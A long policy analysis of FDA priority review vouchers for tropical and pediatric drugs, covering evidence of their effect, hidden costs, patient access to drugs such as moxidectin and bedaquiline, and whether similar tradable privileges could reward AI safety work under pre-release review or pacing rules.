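Makers of drugs for tropical diseases can't expect such sales. Treatment is often short, and a drug that stops transmission reduces its own market, whereas a child with a rare genetic disease may take a drug for life. The voucher is therefore a much larger part of the total reward for a tropical drug. But donors and governments already pay for much of the research on tropical diseases, and the same is true of drugs against security threats. GAO cites a 2018 study which found that 25 of 26 countermeasures in clinical trials had direct or indirect public support. A voucher may make very little difference for a drug that the Department of Defense has already funded.

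### What companies say

GAO interviewed or wrote to seven sponsors, and all seven said vouchers were a factor in their drug development decisions. Six said vouchers were one of several factors, and one said a voucher had been pivotal in its development of a drug. One sponsor said the program had supported its decision to bring a drug already in development to market. Four thought the incentive mattered more to small companies. A small nonprofit, almost certainly Medicines Development for Global Health, which developed moxidectin, said it had relied entirely on selling its voucher to get its drug to the people who needed it.

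These answers deserve some weight because the people who gave them know how their companies make decisions. But GAO chose only sponsors that had received, bought or used a voucher, not companies that had considered a tropical disease project and turned it down. The seven sponsors also stood to gain if Congress kept the programs, and most favored renewal. Calling the voucher "a factor" is also a weak claim, since a company can truthfully say this about a project it would have carried out anyway.

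The seven academic researchers GAO interviewed disagreed about how well vouchers worked as an incentive. Two called the tropical disease program's incentive "not significant" and two called it "somewhat significant." Three had heard anecdotally that pediatric vouchers encouraged companies to start or continue projects. Another said many companies had received pediatric vouchers for drugs they would have produced anyway.

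Accounts of particular decisions are more useful than general statements, and one of the two that stand out concerns bedaquiline, the tuberculosis drug that earned Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen a voucher in 2012. After the phase II trials, some people at Janssen wanted to stop the project and spend the money on more lucrative drugs. Its supporters kept it going partly by pointing to the value of a voucher. Gosnell and colleagues take this story from a 2021 article by Ridley and others, which relied on an unnamed source inside the company. Ridley helped invent the voucher, so he isn't neutral, and nobody had yet sold a voucher when the argument took place. But the story is specific and plausible, and it describes the kind of late decision that a voucher is most likely to influence.

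Goh and colleagues, who want Congress to repeal the tropical disease voucher program, report that patients in more than 150 countries have received about 800,000 courses of bedaquiline. If a voucher saved one such drug, that could do more good than dozens of early projects that go nowhere, but a study that counts trials gives them all the same weight.

Moxidectin is the other strong case. The drug company that owned it was developing it with a WHO research program but withdrew in 2011. Medicines Development for Global Health took over, helped by $13 million it raised against the future voucher. Olliaro, Kuesel and colleagues (2018), in *Creative use of the priority review voucher by public and not-for-profit actors*, call moxidectin the first new FDA-approved treatment for river blindness in 20 years. They work for the two organizations that developed the drug, but the investment is good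 evidence that the voucher helped, because the investors put in their own money and expected the voucher to repay them. Patients were slower to benefit. The WHO's quality check required extensive further trials, and in 2023 Gosnell and colleagues believed that no doses had yet been shipped for use.

A third drug, pretomanid, shows how uncertain such judgments are. The nonprofit TB Alliance developed it for drug-resistant tuberculosis with commitments of more than $100 million from the Gates Foundation and up to $40 million from the US government's aid agency. Gosnell and colleagues guessed that the voucher brought the drug forward by about three months, partly because the TB Alliance seemed to have chosen to keep its voucher for years, which suggested that it didn't need the money. But Goh and colleagues list that voucher as sold for $105 million.

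After examining these cases, one member of the Gosnell team doubted that the tropical program had produced a single high-quality, widely used product that companies would not have developed otherwise. Another thought moxidectin might be one.

### What the lapse can show

The pediatric program's lapse from December 2024 to February 2026 looks like a natural experiment, because only drugs that already had a designation could still earn a voucher. If vouchers drive research, companies should have sped up work on the designated drugs that could win approval by the September 2026 deadline and slowed work on the rest.

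*A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reported one encouraging sign in November, which was that investment in rare disease biotech companies had increased since Congress renewed the program. Investors' interest in vouchers could explain the increase, but so could growing interest in biotech in general. Only a comparison with companies that could never earn a voucher would show which explanation is right.

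Even with good data, the lapse would be hard to interpret. Congress had extended the program seven times, so many investors probably expected it to come back, and the gap of just over a year was short compared with a ten-year project. Voucher prices also rose during the lapse, from about $150 million to $200 million, so the lapse increased the reward for a company with a designated drug close to approval.

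The FDA's internal database would allow a better test. It contains the date of every designation, so an analyst could compare how quickly designated and undesignated drugs moved through trials before, during and after the lapse. Mease and colleagues used that database, but their analysis stops in 2022. GAO, which must give Congress a new study of the program, could ask for the later records.

### How large the effect could be

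The FDA had awarded 15 tropical disease vouchers by December 2025, five of them for long-established medicines. The program can therefore be responsible for developing at most the other ten products so far, or about one every two years. The true figure must be lower, because donors paid for much of the work on several of them. Gosnell and colleagues judged that a large, consistent effect on tropical disease research was unlikely and that a small one was possible, which still seems right.

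The pediatric program is harder to judge because it has produced many more drugs, and most of the ones companies began after 2012 are only now reaching the FDA. Hwang and colleagues found no increase in new projects in the program's early years. Judging by the revenue figures, companies would probably have developed several of the most valuable drugs anyway. Vouchers may have helped some small companies reach their next trial. No study covers the period since 2024, when vouchers have been worth roughly twice as much as before.

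The negative findings are also less independent than they might seem, because all but one of the studies share a co-author. Aaron Kesselheim, the Harvard professor who criticized the Commissioner's voucher, co-wrote the studies by Jain, Hwang, Liu and Goh, and the 2018 study of countermeasures. The exception, by Aerts and colleagues, is the study most likely to have missed a modest effect.

The weak response probably has more to do with timing than with the size of the reward. A company must decide whether to begin a project about ten years before it could receive a voucher, and it receives nothing if the drug fails, as most do. An AI safety voucher might have an advantage, because delay and uncertainty reduce the value of the reward far less when a project takes one year instead of ten. Its effect would also be easier to evaluate if the government spent several years before announcing the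 reward recording how much of the relevant work developers were already doing. Aerts and colleagues had only two years of such data for most diseases.

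## Who pays for vouchers, who gains, and how cash would compare

The evidence that vouchers produced extra research is thin, but a program with small benefits could still be worth keeping if it cost the public nothing. Vouchers do cost the public something, because a company that pays $200 million for one expects to earn the money back, and it can only earn it from the people who pay for its drugs. Supporters have often described vouchers as free. Hamming's *The Promise of Priority Review Vouchers as a Legislative Tool* described the voucher as encouraging drugs for neglected diseases "without burdening taxpayers," and Ridley recalled that several senators thought of it as free. They were right in the narrow sense that Congress spends nothing and the voucher's user pays a fee for the faster review.

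### The hidden payers

Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026) reports Ridley's finding that launching a drug four months sooner can add hundreds of millions of dollars in profit. If the drug's patent expires on a fixed date, insurers and patients pay for the extra months of monopoly. If exclusivity instead lasts a set time from approval, cheap copies also arrive four months sooner, so buyers spend about the same in total but start earlier.

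Olliaro and Torreele argue that American taxpayers and patients around the world bear the cost of "prolonged monopoly pricing." This is true only of drugs whose monopoly ends on a fixed date, and the cost falls mainly on Americans, since a faster FDA decision does not speed up approval in Europe.

The cost can still be large. Biktarvy, the HIV drug that Gilead sped up with its $290 million voucher, earned $10.4 billion in 2022, or about $3.5 billion every four months, according to Gosnell and colleagues. Suppose a fixed patent date gave Gilead four extra months of American sales, worth half of that $3.5 billion. Insurers and patients would have spent about $1.75 billion on the drug in those months, six times what the voucher earned PaxVax, the vaccine developer Congress meant to reward. Not all of that would be new spending, because many of the patients would otherwise have taken another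 HIV drug.

Some buyers do worse. Merck and a smaller partner earned a voucher for an Ebola vaccine. Merck paid $60 million for the partner's share and used the voucher on a cancer drug that brought in $40 million in 2022. Four months of sales at that rate come to about $13 million.

Taxpayers pay too, through the health budget. Boyer, Kroetsch and Ridley, in *Design of a Transferable Exclusivity Voucher Program*, examined seven top-selling drugs and found that insured patients paid at most 13 percent of the annual cost. Insurers, including Medicare and Medicaid, the public programs for older and poorer Americans, paid the rest. Companies have redeemed vouchers for drugs against HIV, diabetes and arthritis, all conditions these programs spend heavily on.

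Vouchers may also delay other companies' drugs while FDA staff work on voucher drugs. In 2016 the director of the agency's Office of New Drugs said the work set aside could include applications for potentially much more serious conditions. The length of these delays is unknown. They are probably small on average, but a drug reviewed by the same division as a voucher drug could wait noticeably longer.

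Patients benefit by getting the favored drug four months earlier. Scaling down the 2006 proposal's estimate for a full year puts this benefit at about $54 million, though the real figure varies enormously. Drugs that need a voucher are rarely significant improvements, so most patients already have something nearly as good. Some will still do better on the new drug, and earlier competition can help insurers negotiate lower prices.

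### Where the sale money went

Gosnell and colleagues traced the proceeds of the five tropical disease vouchers they knew had been sold by 2023. In two cases, the money went at least partly to work on neglected diseases. For benznidazole, half the profits were promised to charitable work, and some of that money pays for outreach to pregnant women with Chagas disease. In the other three cases, the proceeds went to small companies or their shareholders. The proceeds can be hard to trace, as the PaxVax sale shows. Gosnell and colleagues cite a financial filing as evidence that shareholders received all $290 million, but they also cite an article by Ridley and others that credits the sale with supporting PaxVax's work on a chikungunya vaccine.

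Even when a large company keeps its voucher, it can still fund global health work. Johnson & Johnson's public health unit sold the bedaquiline voucher to another part of the company and used the money to expand.

### Did the rewarded drugs reach patients?

To measure use, Gosnell and colleagues divided the number of treatment courses delivered each year by the number of new cases. They had enough data for seven of the 13 products that had earned tropical disease vouchers by the time they wrote, and had only moderate confidence in the results.

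| Product | Courses per 1,000 cases (2023 estimate) | Background or later news |
|---|---|---|
| Nifurtimox | 260 | Bayer has donated it since 2007, long before its 2020 voucher |
| Bedaquiline | 150 | Use has grown much faster than expected |
| Coartem | 136 | On the market since 1999, ten years before its voucher |
| Miltefosine | 56 | Shortages and high prices persist |
| Pretomanid | 23 | First approved in 2019 |
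| Dengvaxia (dengue vaccine) | 0.7 | Safety concerns have hurt demand |
| Moxidectin | 0 | First used in a Ghanaian district in January 2025 |

Of the three most widely used drugs, only bedaquiline was new when it earned its voucher. Its figure of 150 was a projection. Gosnell and colleagues expected shipments to rise from about 4,600 courses a year to 22,000 because an international body that buys tuberculosis drugs had just negotiated a lower price.

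That now looks far too low. Doctors Without Borders counted 37,000 courses between 2012 and 2019, while Goh and colleagues report 800,000 up to January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, patients have received around 125,000 courses a year since 2019, or more than 800 per 1,000 cases. The voucher may have helped keep Janssen working on the drug, but buyers and campaigners had to push the price down before most patients could get it. Olliaro and Torreele point to an argument that the voucher alone more than repaid the company's investment.

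Access to miltefosine has not improved in the same way. Goh and colleagues put the price of a full course at about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan. Asian health programs have faced minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules and long waits for delivery, and the drug's registration has reportedly lapsed in countries across Africa and Latin America. Knight's voucher sale had no discernible effect on any of these problems.

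Approval did not guarantee access even in the United States. Only 13 people a month get benznidazole there, or about one in 2,000 infected Americans each year. Yoshioka and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Goh and colleagues, identified several obstacles. The FDA had approved the drug only for children, although many patients are adults, so the company had little reason to promote it to doctors who treat adults. Uninsured patients faced high costs, pharmacies often dispensed the drug late, and doctors had no clinical guidelines to follow. A voucher does not remove these obstacles, and the company receives it before they appear.

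### Moxidectin, the strongest success

River blindness is caused by a parasitic worm that blackflies spread, almost entirely in Africa. The standard treatment, ivermectin, clears the worm's larvae from the skin, but they return. In a trial that GiveWell's *Medicines Development for Global Health (MDGH)* (2024) cites, 38 percent of people who took moxidectin still had no detectable larvae in the skin a year later, compared with 1.5 percent of those who took ivermectin. Fewer larvae mean fewer infected flies, so moxidectin might end transmission in places where ivermectin has not.

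Medicines Development for Global Health, an Australian nonprofit, acquired the license to moxidectin in 2014. It had no product to sell, and its patients could not pay. Forbes' *20 years of priority review vouchers, a tool for spurring needed drugs* (2026) reports that its head, Mark Sullivan, explained the voucher to nervous investors with diagrams and comparisons to Willy Wonka's golden ticket. The Global Health Investment Fund put in the $13 million, and Glenn Rockman, who worked there, told Forbes that the fund would not have invested without the prospect of a voucher.

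The money paid for the last stages of development and the FDA application. According to Olliaro and colleagues, the nonprofit and its partner, a WHO research program, each contributed about $15 million, and the whole effort may have cost more than $50 million. The FDA approved moxidectin in June 2018, and Novo Nordisk bought the voucher.

Forbes reports that Medicines Development recorded a net gain of A$41 million, about US$28 million, from its voucher. Vouchers were selling for US$80 million to US$110 million at the time, so most of the price probably went to others. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, confirms that investors received a large share. The nonprofit spends A$10 million to A$16 million a year, so the gain would cover about three or four years of costs.

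The nonprofit earned its voucher in 2018, and its leaders promised that year to use the proceeds to subsidize access. Instead, it spent them on extra trials for the WHO's quality check. By June 2024 most of the money was gone, and GiveWell recommended a grant of $637,549 so that the nonprofit could complete the check.

In December 2024, Ghana became the first country with river blindness to approve moxidectin (InfoNTD's *Ghana becomes first river blindness-endemic country to approve moxidectin*, 2024). The next month, health workers gave it to people in one district in a study of whether it could replace ivermectin (UNDP's *A new chapter in the fight against river blindness*). According to Sullivan's *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* (2025), no nonprofit had previously distributed a new medicine without a commercial partner. The WHO added moxidectin to its Essential Medicines List in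 2025. CRTV's *Cameroon Launches « Moxidectin » to Fight River Blindness* (2026) reported an EU-funded project to use it in two health districts.

Most patients still get ivermectin, the older drug. Ghana's campaign across 86 districts was distributing it in November 2026 (Ghanamma's *Free river blindness tablets go house to house in 86 districts* (2026)). The main obstacle to using moxidectin instead is that somebody has to buy it, even though its developer sells it without profit, whereas Merck donates ivermectin. The voucher very probably got moxidectin approved, but it did not secure a buyer for the tablets.

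An AI safety voucher could fail in the same way. If a government awarded it for developing a safety technique, the developer would collect the reward even if no company ever used the technique.

### Paying in cash or in extra monopoly

Governments could reward the same work in other ways. Boyer and colleagues describe three alternatives to the priority review voucher.

| Incentive | What the developer gets | Who pays | Does payment depend on patients getting the drug? |
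|---|---|---|---|
| Cash prize | A lump sum on approval | Taxpayers | Only if the government makes it a condition |
| Advance purchase commitment | A guaranteed price for a set quantity | Governments or donors | Largely, since they pay for doses |
| Transferable exclusivity voucher | Extra months of monopoly for another drug | Insurers and patients using that drug | Only if the law requires an access plan |
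| Priority review voucher | Faster review of another drug | Insurers and patients using that drug, and perhaps other applicants | No |

A cash prize of $200 million would give a developer the same reward as a voucher at current prices. None of the money would go to the buyer of a voucher, no reviewers would have to drop other work, and the government could pay more for a better drug. Unlike with a voucher, the developer would also know the amount in advance. But it would have to trust a future Congress to provide the money, whereas Congress can't cut the tropical disease voucher in an annual budget.

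An advance purchase commitment would have suited moxidectin better, because its developer now needs a buyer. But the donor must promise to buy a product years before anyone knows how good it will be, and a small nonprofit would still need investors to pay for the trials.

A transferable exclusivity voucher is the most powerful of the four. Boyer and colleagues estimate that an extra year without generic competition adds sales with a present value of 42 percent of one year's revenue. The manufacturer keeps 58 percent of that, and pharmacies, wholesalers and other intermediaries take the rest. A year's extension is therefore worth about 25 percent of a year's revenue to the manufacturer, or about $250 million for a drug that sells $1 billion a year.

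The proposal aims for a reward of $1.5 billion, enough to cover clinical trials, failures and some of the cost of getting a drug to patients. To avoid paying much more than that, it would shorten the extension as sales rise, from a full year for drugs with sales under $6 billion to three months for those above $12 billion.

But a bigger reward costs the public more. Since the manufacturer keeps only 58 cents of each dollar of sales, a $1.5 billion reward requires about $2.6 billion in extra brand-name sales. Insurers and patients would pay that amount, less what they would have spent on generics. Boyer and colleagues respond that insurers would spread the cost widely, so $2 billion of extra spending would add only $5 to a $10,000 family premium. Spreading the cost makes it easier to bear but doesn't reduce the total, and patients don't get a drug sooner in return, as they do under a priority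 review voucher.

The European Union has gone furthest with this idea. In 2023 the European Commission proposed an exclusivity voucher that would give companies one extra year of protection for developing important new antibiotics. Such drugs earn little because doctors hold them in reserve to prevent resistance. Ridley told Gosnell and colleagues that he did not expect the proposal to pass.

Forbes reports that EU politicians agreed on a wider reform of drug legislation in 2025. Their deal kept the antibiotic voucher but restricted its use on the best-selling drugs. Companies can earn the voucher only after the European Parliament and the member states formally adopt the regulation and it begins to apply. The deal did not include a priority review voucher. Lisa Goerlitz of the German foundation DSW, which campaigned for one, told Forbes that it was "too complex to add another thing."

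### Why Congress prefers vouchers to cash

Congress would have to appropriate roughly $2 billion a year to replace about ten vouchers a year with cash at $200 million each, and defend that spending against every other use of the money, including grants for the same diseases. Vouchers need no appropriation, and their cost is spread across insurance premiums and public drug spending, where few voters will notice it.

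Matt Clancy, an economist, recalled that the US Department of Agriculture once considered similar vouchers for veterinary medicine. A government colleague objected that the vouchers' only merit was hiding the cost. Murray Lumpkin, a former FDA official now at the Gates Foundation, considered the hidden cost a major advantage, and told Gosnell and colleagues that he would be surprised if Congress accepted changes that cost money. Attempts to create exclusivity vouchers in the United States had failed before Congress adopted the priority review voucher.

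A reasonable defense of vouchers is that if Congress would never appropriate the cash, an inefficient reward may be better than none. This holds only if vouchers lead to drugs that would not otherwise exist, which is where the evidence is weakest.

### Reforms and the objections to them

The most common proposal is to make companies submit an access plan. Ridley wants them to set out where they will register the drug, who their partners will be and how they will sell it, so that the public can hold them to the plan. Others want companies to supply the drug at cost in poor countries. But a plan may achieve little. Miltefosine's developers signed access agreements at the start, and Olliaro told Forbes that the company that later applied to the FDA ignored them. The FDA also has no mandate to police sales abroad. Delivery costs money too, so an access requirement without a larger reward would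 make the voucher less attractive to small developers.

Clancy suggested awarding the voucher only after a certain number of people had received treatment. This would tie the reward to what patients need but delay it. Moxidectin's first patients outside trials received it more than six years after FDA approval. At a 10 percent discount rate, a wait that long cuts the value of a $200 million voucher to about $108 million, and the investors who made the project possible might have refused to fund it. Congress could instead let a company sell the voucher at approval but receive part of the price only once the drug reached patients.

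A stricter novelty rule has fewer opponents, though it would change little if companies have already run out of old drugs to register. The European proposal would have excluded any drug whose main ingredient had won approval more than two years earlier. Ridley would count only approvals by strict regulators, which protects a developer that registers first in an affected country. Under that rule, benznidazole might still have qualified for a voucher, because doctors had mainly used it in Latin America.

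Ridley also wants Congress to limit the supply of vouchers. He told Gosnell and colleagues that the price should be about $200 million to provide an adequate incentive. He added that moxidectin's investors, who had expected that much, said they would not make such an investment again. Sullivan calculates that a $100 million voucher would not justify investing before the middle or end of phase II trials.

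Under a fixed cap, a company could develop a qualifying drug and find that the year's vouchers had run out. Drugs for children with rare diseases would also have to compete with drugs for tropical diseases for the same vouchers. Congress could reduce supply more fairly by excluding products that already have a profitable market, such as the COVID-19 vaccines. The case for any limit is weaker now that vouchers sell for about $200 million, and Rockman told Forbes that he is still willing to invest based on the prospect of a future voucher.

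Some people would restrict vouchers to developers that need the money. Ridley disagrees, because large companies bring expertise and are "vulnerable to being publicly shamed." Sullivan would require every recipient to reinvest the proceeds in global health. That might suit a nonprofit, but private investors would have much less reason to fund a company that could not pay them back.

Goh and colleagues think Congress should repeal the tropical disease program, and offer reforms only as a second choice. Repeal would end the awards for old drugs and the burden on insurers and reviewers. It would also remove the incentive that paid for moxidectin's final stages of development. Medicines Development has already raised money for a possible leprosy treatment on the prospect of another voucher. Unless Congress replaced the vouchers with cash, projects like this would have to rely on donors while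 rich countries are cutting their aid budgets.

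## Which regulatory privileges in AI could be traded

Companies pay $200 million for a drug voucher because they may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. No comparable law stops an AI developer from releasing a new model, so developers would have no reason to pay for a faster review. To reward safety work with vouchers, a government would need either a delay that developers can't avoid or some other privilege they would want to buy.

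### What developers have to wait for now

The closest thing to a federal review of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability, comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model." The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners." Under section 3(c), agencies may not treat these provisions as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit.

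Developers cared how long even a voluntary window would be. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

The government already had a testing program at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements that let CAISI evaluate the major developers' models before release. CAISI looks for national security risks, especially help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

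On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using two models it had released days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut the models off for every customer in response. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls of this kind. Officials worried about a technique for getting around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

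Two weeks later the government let a small group of security organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Anthropic said that the government had lifted the remaining restrictions (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong, which makes it hard to say what standard the model had failed.

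That month, at the administration's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers, all approved by the administration (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies got the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

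These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Section 3(c) limits only the powers that agencies can claim under the June order. It doesn't affect the export control laws that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic, or stop officials from making requests that a company finds hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form." A developer therefore needs no permission to release a model, but the government can still stop a particular release, as it did in June. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said officials were choosing who got access without law, process or oversight.

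A voucher could not shorten a delay like Anthropic's because the delay had no timetable. The FDA publishes its review goals, so the buyer of a drug voucher knows roughly how much time the voucher will save. On June 12, nobody could have told Anthropic whether its models would be unavailable for a week or a year.

Since then the government has relied on voluntary measures. The White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the tests take or what happens to a model that does badly.

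On September 29, six companies signed an accord with Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

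Voluntary testing abroad also depends on developers' goodwill. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

State laws don't make developers wait for approval either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it, and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.

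The bill in Congress closest to an FDA-style review is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes a White House plan that would instead override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted that plan by July, and no federal law requires a review before release.

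### Proposals that would create a wait

The most prominent proposal for a compulsory delay comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies it would bind. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of capability gains.

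Two of these principles could create something like the FDA's wait. Under the testing principle, government or licensed private testers could block a model's release or its further training inside the company, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the essay. Under the pace principle, a company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

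Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build still better ones. Under the proposed speed limit, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. The company could sell the model in the meantime.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, although safety and security teams can use it. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quoted Amodei as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial", because he thinks the leading American developers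 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to competition and investor pressure. A law would make every company wait, so none would lose ground to its rivals by waiting alone.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks to that process. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, although the real delay would be shorter because researchers could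 keep using the previous model.

### Four tests for a tradable privilege

For a privilege to work like a drug voucher, it must remove a delay or burden that companies can't avoid, and that relief must be worth money to them. The government must be able to grant the privilege without lowering a safety standard, and the holder must be able to sell it to another company.

| Privilege | Does the burden bind? | Is relief worth money? | Can the safety standard stay the same? | Could a holder sell it? |
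|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pre-release review | No, because testing is voluntary | Yes, if review became mandatory | Yes, if the tests did not change | Yes |
| Shorter mandated wait | Not yet law | Yes | No, because the wait is the safety measure | Yes, but each sale would reduce safety |
| Faster data-center permits and grid connection | Yes | Yes | Yes for AI models, less clearly for the grid | Partly |
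| Faster decisions on chip export licenses | Yes, for some countries | Yes | In principle | Yes |
| Exemption from AI rules | Barely, because there are few rules | A little | No | Yes, but each sale would reduce safety |
| Protection from liability | It removes a risk, not a delay | Probably | No, if it were for sale | Not safely |

Pre-release review would pass all four tests if Congress made it mandatory and set a timetable for it. As with FDA review, the delay would come from the time testers need, so a developer could in principle get an earlier decision on the same evidence. Whether testers could work faster without missing things is a separate problem.

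Holders of such a voucher would have a reason to want slow reviews, because its value depends on how much faster the priority review is than the ordinary one. If the government hired more testers and cut every review from 60 days to 20, the vouchers would lose most of their value, so the companies holding them might lobby against the change even though it would help everyone else.

A mandated wait fails the test of safety, though it otherwise looks like a good candidate because it would be compulsory and expensive. The FDA takes ten months over a standard review because its staff have other work, and the time an application spends in the queue does not make patients safer. Amodei's waiting period is meant to stop a new model from accelerating research before people understand it, so a company that bought its way out would be buying an exemption from a safety measure. Congress could shorten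 the wait for developers that had proved their own model safe, but those developers could not sell that proof to another company.

Faster permits and grid connections for data centers are more promising in some ways. Companies can't train or run large models without electricity, and they often wait years for a connection to the grid. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a site that is ready except for power. At 10 percent a year, a four-month wait costs it about $330 million in financing alone, more than a drug voucher costs. Speeding up the site's permits also doesn't affect how carefully anyone tests the models that will run there.

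But grid operators can't speed up one customer's connection as easily as the FDA can speed up a drug review. The FDA can use voucher fees to hire more reviewers, while a new substation takes years to build, so moving one data center forward often means moving others back. The federal government also controls only part of the process, because states regulate most local electricity service. It could offer faster federal permits, but Trump ordered agencies in July 2025 to speed those up for large data centers, so companies have little reason to buy a voucher for something they already get free.

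Chip export licenses come closest to the FDA model today. American companies need the Commerce Department's permission to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Under the department's regulations, the government has 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president. A voucher could entitle any exporter that bought it to an answer in 45 days, under the same criteria. The exporter would not have to do any safety work itself.

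However, a license decision depends on who will use the chips and for what, and the department can't easily undo a mistake after the chips ship. Politicians who worry about China would also object to letting companies pay for faster exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that Amodei supports three bills before Congress to restrict chip exports.

Exemptions from AI rules would be worth little while there are so few rules. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations that get in their way. A tradable waiver would exempt a company from a rule because someone else had done useful safety work. This would put people at risk unless the rule doesn't protect anyone, in which case the government should repeal it for everyone.

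### Dean Ball's trade of certification for liability protection

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for transferable vouchers that reward AI safety work. Policy analyst Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the closest developed idea, which is to give developers legal protection in return for meeting a safety standard.

Lawmakers would set up a commission, which would license private organizations to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to have one of these organizations certify it and audit it every year. In exchange, the developer would be protected from lawsuits for damages by people harmed when a customer misused its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behavior. The organization could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission could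 withdraw the license of an organization that ignored violations.

Unlike the June order, Ball's scheme offers developers a definite benefit for accepting outside scrutiny. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that voluntary testing would work when companies could not tell what they would gain from it. A developer also can't easily predict how courts will treat harm that a customer caused with its model. Certification would reduce that uncertainty and give auditors paying customers.

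Developers would choose and pay their certifiers, so certifiers might compete for business by being lenient. Ball relies on the commission to prevent this, so the scheme needs a government body that can recognize weak standards. Yet part of the appeal of private certifiers is that they might know more than the government.

There is also a deeper disagreement about lawsuits. Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation" should not protect them. Ball's certificate would require more than following the law, so it isn't quite what Amodei rejects. But it would still protect a certified developer that was merely careless about misuse, because only gross negligence would cancel the protection. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is vital, although too weak to work alone.

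Whoever is right, Ball's trade works only because the protection can't be sold. The certifier has audited the developer that gets it, so the public gives up some right to sue in return for a more careful developer. If a university could earn the protection by inventing a better way to detect deception in models, then sell the protection to a developer, that developer would have less to fear from lawsuits even if it was careless and never used the method. A drug voucher doesn't have this problem, because the buyer's drug still has to meet the FDA's standard.

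### What 60 days could be worth

If the United States adopted a mandatory pre-release review, skipping part of it could be very valuable. For example, if a developer has $50 billion in yearly revenue and its new model would raise that by 20 percent, or $10 billion a year, releasing the model 60 days earlier would bring in about $1.6 billion more ($10 billion × 60/365).

That is revenue, and the developer has to pay out of it for the chips and electricity that run the model for the new customers, whereas a pill usually costs very little to make. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows what would remain if chips and electricity took half the revenue.

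| Assumptions | Extra revenue | Left after costs of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue, 20 percent rise, 60 days earlier | $1.64 billion | $820 million |
| The model raises revenue by only 5 percent | $410 million | $205 million |
| Release only 14 days earlier | $385 million | $190 million |
| Release 90 days earlier | $2.47 billion | $1.23 billion |
| The developer has $5 billion in revenue | $164 million | $82 million |

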